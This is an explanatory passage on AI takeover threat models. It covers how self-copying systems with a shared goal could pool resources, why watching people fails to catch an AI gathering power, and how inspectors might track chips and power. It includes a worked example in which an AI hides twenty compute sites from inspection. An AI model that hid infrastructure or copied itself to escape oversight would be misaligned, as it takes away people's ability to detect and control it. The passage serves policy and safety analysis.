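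Copying an AI system costs money because each copy needs a computer and electricity. Copies that kept separate accounts and did the same work would also compete with one another and drive down their own earnings. After enough time apart, some might even betray the others. These limits on copying would matter much less for copies that shared a goal and pooled their income, because each new copy would help the others instead of competing with them.

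The larger difficulty is that people look for dangerous concentrations of power by watching other people. A human who wants to seize a government needs generals, officials and supporters, any of whom can refuse or reveal the plan, but a system that copies itself needs only more computers. Inspectors would therefore have to track chips and electricity, which is feasible while a few companies make the most advanced chips and the largest data centres use as much power as a city. Tracking them would become much harder if a system could build its own chips underground or in space.

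Suppose inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of finding each hidden site, and an AI system built twenty. It would have about an 88 per cent chance of keeping at least one hidden, so inspection alone would probably fail to contain it. But inspectors would almost certainly find some of the sites. If the other systems were willing and able to punish the first discovery severely enough, the system would have a good reason not to build any.
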